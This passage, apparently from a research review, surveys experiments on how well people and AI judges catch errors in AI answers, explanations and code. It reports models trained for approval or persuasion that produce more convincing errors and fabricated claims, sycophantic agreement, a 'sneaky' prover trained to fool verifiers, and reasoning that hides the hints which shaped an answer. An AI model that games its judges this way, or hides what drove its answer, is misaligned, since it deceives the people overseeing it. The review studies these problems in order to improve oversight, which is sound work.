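A later experiment supports that reading, with AI judges in place of people. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models from the Qwen3 family answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. Zhou used a withheld key to check which answers were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

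That 20% is artificially low, because Zhou made the model answer without written reasoning. This was a way of controlling how many errors there were to exploit. If *a* is the share of correct answers, then

acceptance rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × false positive rate − *a* × false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between acceptance and truth can therefore never exceed 1 − *a*. With the model at 21% accuracy, the ceiling was 79 percentage points and the gap reached 74. With written reasoning the model was right 84% of the time, and the gap was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on problems that the model mostly gets wrong. But even the model that reasoned had 54% of its remaining wrong answers accepted after training.

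Using other judges did not fix this. Zhou showed the trained model's wrong answers to models from the Llama and Gemma families, which had played no part in the training, and they accepted more of them than before. A panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%. The accepted errors were shorter on average than before, so padding does not explain why they were accepted.

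One change that did work was requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, versus 72% when it was told to recompute the solution and compare. The judge's own answer is independent evidence, so it accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. However, a judge that can't solve the problem will also reject right answers.

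*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more direct version of the incentive, in which Qwen3 models earned reward only for shifting a receiver's belief. In one setting, based on Old Bailey material and with a stubborn receiver, the model made about one fabricated claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. Fabrication became more common in training against the stubborn receiver than against a neutral one.

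### What people's preferences reward

The experiments so far show what happens if the reward favours convincing errors, but not whether real preference data favours them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three kinds of reply to a user who holds one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agrees with the user.

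The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a user's misconception above unexplained corrections 95% of the time. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing replies still won 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they erred because they could not tell which of two good arguments was true, not because they wanted their own views confirmed.

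Sharma and colleagues made this test hard on purpose by picking each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts for its high score with a preference model. The results also count in favour of justifications, because a true answer did much better with reasons than without them. A model that gave no arguments would therefore lose to a flattering one more often.

More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than people often think. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies in three large human-preference datasets endorsed the user's claim. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators in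 five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Some results were worse than the average. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferences in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment went against it by 2.3 points. The choice of raters and instructions evidently matters a great deal, and a developer who trains on one dataset may reward an error that they would penalise if they trained on another.

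### Training for persuasion and the accuracy of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with human listeners, in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, mostly with an AI that could search the web and whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

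To train for persuasion, the researchers built a reward model from 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both changes were small, and the differences between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

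The number of factual claims in a conversation, whether true or false, predicted how persuasive it was. Making false claims does not seem to have helped in itself. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that made more factual claims also tended to get more wrong, so the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims.

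The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that newer models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was wrong.

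If true and false claims persuade equally well, the likelihood ratio of being persuaded is about 1, and the listener's conviction is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true. In the programming task, by contrast, approval was still some evidence that the answer was correct. The listeners here had conversations of about 14 minutes on public policy and nothing to gain from catching an error, so we can't assume that people who check results for a living would do as badly.

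Persuasive models can also be accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of those claims scored above the accuracy threshold. This result covers only one model at one time, but it suggests that the trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy may be weakening. If so, people persuaded by a model would be right more often because the model is right more often, even if they were no better at spotting errors.

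### Two attempted remedies

If training can make errors harder to see, perhaps it can also make them easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, turned the problem into a contest with three roles:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model in the role of "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
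3. In the role of "sneaky" prover, a model earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

The idea is that a solution simple enough for a weak verifier to check will also be simple enough for a person in a hurry. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, which a developer would have to keep out of use. It also needs problems with known answers, because without them developers couldn't correct the verifier when it accepts a wrong solution.

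Training a model to write checkable solutions can reduce its accuracy somewhat, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. This avoided the loss of accuracy, but the experiment did not measure how much the translations help people.

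Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed when customers rate an AI assistant. A customer who rates a shopping assistant right after the conversation is judging by how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what happens after the purchase before asking for the rating. Because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant told the customer, false promises no longer raise the rating. In training, a larger AI model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

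Two hundred people then tested the assistants. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features they could not see. Immediately after the conversation, they rated the conventionally trained assistant 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight-trained one 3.69. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. Customers of the hindsight-trained assistant averaged 0.43, while those of the conventional one averaged −0.16, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Regret rates were 64% with the conventional assistant and 23% with the hindsight-trained one.

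Customers' immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with how well they had done when they used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not when they used the conventional one. Their approval had become informative because the assistant had stopped exploiting it, not because they were better at checking. Every product in this simplified shop had a list of true features that could settle the outcome. Career or medical advice has no such list, so a simulated outcome would be a guess.

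### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a model with no tendency to mislead may give reasons that played no part in producing its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models each multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint to the prompt the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

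A newer test, based on Zhou's judge, does not require anyone to read the reasoning. The judge was told to solve each problem itself and then compare its answer with the one it was shown. If it had solved the problems independently, it would have accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake, which its own error rate limits to about 7% of cases. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers, so the answers it was shown must have influenced its own solutions.

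An unfaithful justification can still be sound. Suppose a prompt includes a hint that the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3. The model adopts them, then writes out a factorisation it didn't use to find them. The factorisation misrepresents how the model got its answer, but it is still a valid proof, and a reader can check the solutions by substituting them into the equation.

Faithfulness matters when the reader can't check every step, because the reader then relies on the answer having followed from the reasons, so that different facts would have led to a different answer. If the model fixed the answer before composing the reasons, it might have argued just as well for the opposite, so the reasons are poor evidence that the answer is right. Faithfulness matters most when the claim is about the model itself. If a model that screens job applications reports that it ignored the applicants'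 ages, good reasoning about their qualifications can't show whether that is true. Somebody would have to change the ages and see whether the decisions change.

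## Experiments with factual answers: explanations compared with sources

To compare ways of checking, researchers keep the AI's answers fixed and vary the material people can use to check them, whereas the training experiments changed the model and kept the way of checking fixed. Factual answers suit this comparison because researchers can usually use a text the AI did not write to determine whether they are right.

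### The same answers with different help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, made the most direct comparison. They had 162 American adults check a table that an AI had filled in from three news articles about research on threatened animals. There were five entries per article, such as the place of the study and its main finding, and on average 30% of the entries that people saw were wrong. Each person belonged to one of three groups of 54:

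- The full-article group could open and search the article.
- The passage group saw three paragraphs from it, which a standard search formula had picked for their overlap in wording with the entry.
- The explanation group saw a language model's explanation of why the entry was right. The model had the whole article to work from, but the people did not.

One article reported that leaving out carrion for predators cut predation on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the wrong entry, the feeding raised breeding success by 35% and reduced predator sightings by 70%. A reader can check these numbers against the article, but not with an explanation alone.

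| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong entries accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct entries rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group recognised far fewer of the wrong entries than either of the other groups. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the explanation group took little more than half the time, so accuracy and time alone could make explanations seem equally effective and faster.

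The calculated rates follow from the acceptance and accuracy figures. Accepting a correct entry adds to both. Accepting a wrong entry adds only to acceptance, and rejecting a wrong entry adds only to accuracy. If *f* is the false positive rate and 30% of entries are wrong, then

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × *f* − 0.3 × (1 − *f*)

For the explanation group the left side is 0.057, so *f* is about 0.6.

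Suppose each group checks 100 entries, 30 of them wrong. The full-article group accepts about 8 wrong entries and rejects 6 correct ones, which makes 14 mistakes. The explanation group accepts 18 wrong entries and rejects 1 correct one, which makes 19. The totals are fairly close because the explanation group hardly ever rejects a correct entry, and there are more correct entries than wrong ones.

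Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a more accurate AI. If only 10% of entries were wrong and each group accepted right and wrong entries at the same rates as before, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy, at 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the passages, yet it would still miss 60% of the errors. Someone who accepted every entry unread would score 90%. Overall accuracy treats accepting a wrong entry and rejecting a correct one as equally harmful. In a dataset, accepting a wrong entry is usually worse, because it goes into the analysis, while somebody may recheck a rejected one.

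People were about 3.5 times as likely to accept a correct entry as a wrong one with the full article, 4.4 times with the passages and 1.6 times with the explanations. They did not notice the difference, and their average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. The explanation group trusted the AI that had filled in the table more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3), but trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted their article or passages.

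Accuracy hardly differed between the groups on entries for short facts, such as a location, but the explanation group did worse than the full-article group on entries that listed or summarised several things. Those are also the entries people would most like help with.

### Were the explanations set up to fail?

The experiment by Irons and colleagues was artificial to some extent. They told the explaining model to justify every entry, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would "check the answer". The model sometimes argued against a wrong entry anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A model not told to justify every entry would presumably have done so more often. The errors were also artificial, because all the AI's real entries turned out to be correct and the researchers had to ask the model for plausible false ones. The participants were members of the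 public, who had less reason to care about the table than a professional who needs it.

The search query included the AI's entry, so a false entry could influence which paragraphs came up, though not their content. The passage group's high rate of wrong rejections may be due to correct entries that three paragraphs were not enough to confirm.

An older experiment avoids the problems with the explainer and the artificial errors. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers Wikipedia-based claims that other people had written to be hard to judge. GPT-3.5 received ten relevant passages and had to decide whether each claim was true and explain why. Nobody told it which side to take, and it got 22% of the claims wrong.

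People who read GPT-3.5's explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people who read the passages and 59% for people with no help. People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages. When GPT-3.5 was right, readers of its explanations judged 87% of claims correctly, against 79% for readers of the passages. When it was wrong, readers of its explanations judged only 35% correctly, against 54% with passages and 49% with no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, so they do not seem to have become suspicious.

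Each group had only 16 people, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. But Irons and colleagues found the same pattern of similar overall accuracy, much less time and more missed errors with a newer model, more people and a different task. The instruction to justify therefore probably doesn't account for the whole effect, though it may well have made it larger.

### Showing both

Si and colleagues showed a fifth group both the explanation and the passages, with references from the explanation to the passages. These people took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently did read the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, between the results for explanations alone and passages alone. The groups were too small to establish either difference, but there was no sign that the explanation added anything useful to the passages in these cases.

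Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources together on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using replies from "Theta", a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. The replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, mostly accurate web pages.

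| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, which counts in their favour. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good check should. But whatever people saw, their agreement was almost no evidence that Theta was right, since the likelihood ratios all lie between 0.86 and 1.08. One reason is that Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible from the start.

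Another reason is that few people opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and only 45 did so in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Reading the pages may not explain all of that difference, because careful people may be more likely to click.

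In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. The participants first answered questions in their own way, then returned to them with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 47 such attempts, they changed their final answer 3 times and became more confident 19 times. Questioning the AI further, as Schwartz did about *Varghese*, seems to reassure people more often than it corrects them. Participants gave a right answer after a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and 7 of those cases involved checking sources.

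People look at evidence much more often when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI classed each claim as true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage; half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw one of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw neither.

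Only three of the 208 people opened no evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% in the control group, which saw no explanations, and 55% to 57% in the groups that saw them. Explanations therefore replaced some of the reading, but this did no measurable harm. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without explanations, 39% with explanations of the verdict and 32% with explanations of the uncertainty, and the differences were not significant. They used correct verdicts 73%, 76% and 71% of the time, respectively. If using a correct verdict and declining a wrong one both count as good decisions, each group made good decisions in 68% to 70% of cases.

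This is the best result for explanations in any of these fact-checking experiments, probably because the explanations quoted documents that readers could open with one click. Readers could then see whether a quotation meant what the AI took it to mean. One participant reported spotting "errors in the AI's logic" this way.

The experiment cannot show how much the documents reduced acceptance of wrong verdicts, because every participant had them. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so cautious participants could avoid deciding whether a claim was true. Warren and colleagues had introduced this choice because people in early trials concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. That focus on the evidence is encouraging, but because of the choice, the 36% is not comparable with the 60% in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

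Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Some participants then judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. This habit would be risky with AI-written text, because the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to invent plausible statistics.

### What gives a wrong explanation away

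Some people rejected wrong explanations even without seeing any sources. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself, which accounted for 41% of these cases. For example, one true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former Chief Justice of the United States, had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but its explanation was that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

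Kim and colleagues found similar contradictions in three of the twelve explanations they used for wrong answers. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction thus did little more than cancel the increase in agreement that came with an explanation, and most readers either missed it or were not put off by it. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

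An explanation can also fail to support its conclusion even if every statement in it is true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied this with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024 preprint, published in conference proceedings in 2025). The researchers had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." for true statements and "This is TRUE because..." for false ones. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their rating.

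A wrong verdict on a news headline, given without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, so most of the total effect came from the verdict alone. When a deceptive explanation for a false headline did not logically support the verdict, belief was 0.35 points lower than when it did. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference, but people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more susceptible to a deceptive explanation for it.

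The preprint's title claims that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, but this result may partly reflect where people's ratings started. Danry and colleagues compared how far each kind of explanation moved those ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people start out with mostly correct beliefs, deceptive explanations will move them further even if they are no more persuasive. The comparison between deceptive explanations and wrong verdicts given without an explanation does not have this problem.

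One of the preprint's trivia examples is mislabelled. It marks the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This does not affect the results above, which come from the news headlines, though errors in an answer key can distort measurements of how well people judge truth.

Wen and colleagues found that training for approval made models' wrong arguments more consistent. Readers who rely on contradictions and bad logic as warning signs may therefore catch fewer errors as models improve at arguing.

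### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people have little reason to check. They disagree with the view, which the results so far might suggest, that people are simply too lazy or too trusting to use explanations well.

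To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The task was to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A maze lets researchers vary the difficulty without requiring specialist knowledge, and a wrong path always had to pass through a wall somewhere. The AI named an exit and in some conditions also showed its path:

- On small and medium mazes, a highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance.
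- A written path ("left, up, right, up...") contained the same information but was harder to follow. It did not reduce overreliance compared with a bare answer.
- If the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version.
- Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

These findings make it hard to argue that explanations always increase overreliance. They also show that a good explanation has to help people check the AI's answer. The highlighted path does this by showing people where to look in the maze, which is evidence the AI does not control. The coloured path also points out the error. An AI that had made an honest mistake about a historical date could not do that, because it would not have detected the mistake.

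Si and colleagues also tested showing people explanations for both answers. GPT-3.5 argued that each claim was true and also that it was false, much like a single round of a two-sided AI debate. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the claims it got right, because people sometimes chose the wrong argument. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, GPT-3.5 wrote one explanation that put him third and another that put him fifth. Readers could not tell from the two texts which number was right. Since GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with ordinary explanations or source passages.

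In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever form the explanation takes. As an account of how people catch errors, this fits most of the experiments. The highlighted path, which people could compare with the maze, helped them. People who received explanations in the study by Irons and colleagues had no article to compare them with, and they missed most of the errors. Warren and colleagues put the evidence beside the explanations, and the explanations did not increase overreliance.

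Being able to verify an answer is not enough. People who had both the passages and an explanation from GPT-3.5 could have checked one against the other, but they still agreed with wrong explanations 57% of the time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people could have opened a link and didn't. The account by Vasconcelos and colleagues is more informative here because it includes the effort of checking and the reward for it.

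The rule also doesn't distinguish verifying an answer from refuting it. The population figures in the explanation about Brazil are enough to show that something is wrong with a "yes", just as the muddled text of the *Varghese* opinion was enough to reject the opinion. But if the figures had supported the "yes", a reader would still have had to check them against another source.

People also want to save time. In the first two experiments, explanations cut the time participants needed by about half or more compared with reading the full source or ten passages. Someone choosing a film with help from an AI that is nearly always right may reasonably accept missing more errors to save that time. The saving is not worthwhile for a legal filing or a medical dataset if it more than doubles the share of errors that people miss.

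The table below compares acceptance of wrong answers within each study. Comparisons between studies mean little because the tasks and participants' options differed. In the study by Si and colleagues, acceptance means reaching the same wrong verdict as GPT-3.5, although only participants given its ordinary explanation had seen that verdict.

| Study | Task | What people were shown | Acceptance of wrong answers |
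|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Check entries taken from science news | Full article; three passages; AI explanation | 26%; 19%; 60% (calculated) |
| Si and colleagues | Judge claims true or false | No help; passages; explanation; both; opposing explanations | 51%; 46%; 65%; 57%; 44% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer hard factual questions | Answer only; explanation; links; both | 78%; 83%; 68%; 77% |
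| Warren and colleagues | Decide whether to use an AI's verdict | Evidence only; evidence and verdict explanation; evidence and uncertainty explanation | 36%; 39%; 32% |
| Danry and colleagues | Rate false headlines from 1 to 5 | Wrong verdict; wrong verdict with explanation | Belief up 0.71 points; up 1.03 points |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Find the exit of a large maze | Highlighted path; written path; path with the error in colour | Lower than with a bare answer; no clear difference; 0% |

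## Experiments with code: reading explanations compared with running the program

An AI that writes a program usually also describes it in comments or a summary. A person can judge that description, read the code, or run the code on their own inputs. Running the code gives partly independent evidence because, although the AI wrote the program, it cannot tailor the output to inputs chosen afterwards.

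### A plausible assertion that is wrong

An *assertion* is a line in a program that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Some researchers have proposed that people review short AI-written assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

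One of their examples concerns a function called `common`, which takes two lists of numbers and returns the numbers that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it should return [2, 3]. A language model wrote this assertion about the result, `ret`, for the lists `l1` and `l2`:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
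```

The assertion goes through the first list and keeps every number that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. It then sorts these numbers and requires the result to match them. If a number appears twice in the first list, the assertion keeps it twice, because it counts occurrences in the result, not in the first list. The assertion still sounds right, and the condition about occurring once seems to deal with repeats.

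Only 10% of the programmers who judged this assertion saw that it was wrong, while 92% saw that another assertion about the same function was right. So they accepted the wrong assertion almost as often as the right one.

Running the function on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes the error. The function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares [1] with [1, 1] and stops the program. Someone who knows that [1] is the correct result can see that the assertion is wrong without following its logic. However, they have to try a first list that contains a repeated number. Neither of the two examples in the function's documentation has one, so the wrong assertion passes both.

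The full experiment had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, and 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Each assertion appeared in five conditions:

- with an exact comment, which described the same condition as the assertion
- with an over-specified comment, which added a requirement
- with an under-specified comment, which left one out
- with an incorrect comment, which did both
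- with no comment.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not their judgment was right. They were about 1.45 times as likely to accept a correct assertion as an incorrect one (74% versus 51%), so if half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer accepts has a 59% chance of being correct. The results for single functions are less certain, since only about 14 people judged each assertion on average, and some were the reverse of the overall pattern. For example, most participants rejected the correct assertion for a function that matches parentheses.

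Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. With under-specified comments, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy was significant only in comparison with exact comments. The experiment does not show that other kinds of bad comment do the same harm. An under-specified comment may contain no false statement and still mislead by omission, as selected evidence does.

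Ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an input that would make it fail, but mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. A reader with no suspicion has little reason to look for such an input. The experiment measured how often reading fails, but it had no group that ran the assertions, so it can't show how much running them would have helped.

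### Business users who saw only an explanation

Unlike programmers, many people who use AI to analyse data can't read the code, so they depend on the AI's account of what it did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from an invented television company. A Llama model had written the code, revised it until it ran without errors, and explained its methods and results. The researchers corrected any explanation that did not match the code.

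They also did a lot to make participants suspicious. A notice on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, the instructions asked for shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Participants nevertheless missed many flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge:

- Asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed.
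- Asked why sales peaked on certain dates, it ignored holidays and seasons. Most participants missed this, although they worked in marketing or sales.
- Asked how to maximise sales, it considered only values within the range of past data, so it never tried, for example, a larger advertising budget than before. Nobody noticed.
- Asked to add variables that help predict sales, it left out useful ones. Nobody named a missing variable.

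People noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Some of these flaws are matters of judgment, and listing shortcomings is harder than accepting or rejecting an answer, so the results are not comparable with the programmers' 49%. However, it is hard to attribute the results to blind trust.

The participants needed to run the code with different inputs, such as prices of $850 and $1,150, or compare the forecasts with the next few weeks' sales. Rerunning the code unchanged would only have produced the same numbers. One participant, a chief marketing officer, complained that there was no data to back up the results and that "we're just supposed to trust" them.

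In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into separate steps. Eight of nine people then noticed the untested prices. When the researchers also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed them, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws on half of the tasks.

### Making it easier to see what the code does

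People who can run code may still miss errors in it. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) had 12 programmers assess answers from ChatGPT and from people on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tried out code from at least one answer. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe it.

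The model was GPT-3.5, and 52% of its answers to a larger set of 517 questions contained errors. That rate is weak evidence about current models. Kabir and colleagues' more lasting finding is that people often missed errors when checking an answer meant running it in a programming environment or reading long documentation.

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when running the code takes almost no effort. They built an editor that displays the values of variables beside each line of a program and updates them after every edit. Eight people used this display, while another nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see the values. Both groups could run the program, but the second group had to work harder to see what it did.

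The first task was to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five programs the AI suggested were wrong. Three people without the display submitted programs that handled ties incorrectly, and did not realise it. One of them had never run the code. The other two had run a single suggestion on the supplied text and had not noticed that two pairs were tied. One of those two had also relied on the comments in the code, where they had read that the program resolved ties alphabetically. Among the eight people with the display, five saw the tie in the intermediate values, and the other three found the problem by reading the code or writing their own tests.

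The second task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the display ran out of time before deciding which suggestions to use, which Ferdowsi and colleagues count as underreliance. On both tasks, everyone with the display judged the suggestions correctly.

The study had so few people that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206), so Ferdowsi and colleagues' conclusion that the display prevents both errors is too strong. The study provides better evidence that the display saved effort on the dog task. People who had it spent 14% of their time in the suggestions panel, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. On the letter task it did not significantly reduce effort, possibly because everyone who had it then tried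 to fix the error they had found.

A similar display can help with AI agents, which edit and run code over many steps. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool that shows each change an agent makes to the code. In one test, people had to find a bug in an agent that repairs programs. The agent's change never reached the code, although the tool it used returned a success message. Three of the five people with AgentStepper found the bug, as did one person in the control group. The numbers are tiny, but the example is useful because someone who read only the message would have believed that the repair had worked.

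### AI reviewers

AI models have also become good at finding errors by reading code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed, either before or after the project adopted the change. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, so it found most of these bugs mainly by reading and searching.

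This is strong evidence that reading code can find bugs, though the measure does not count false alarms. The reviewers did much worse on two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. Some also believed misleading comments and descriptions, the same mistake one person made in the letter task.

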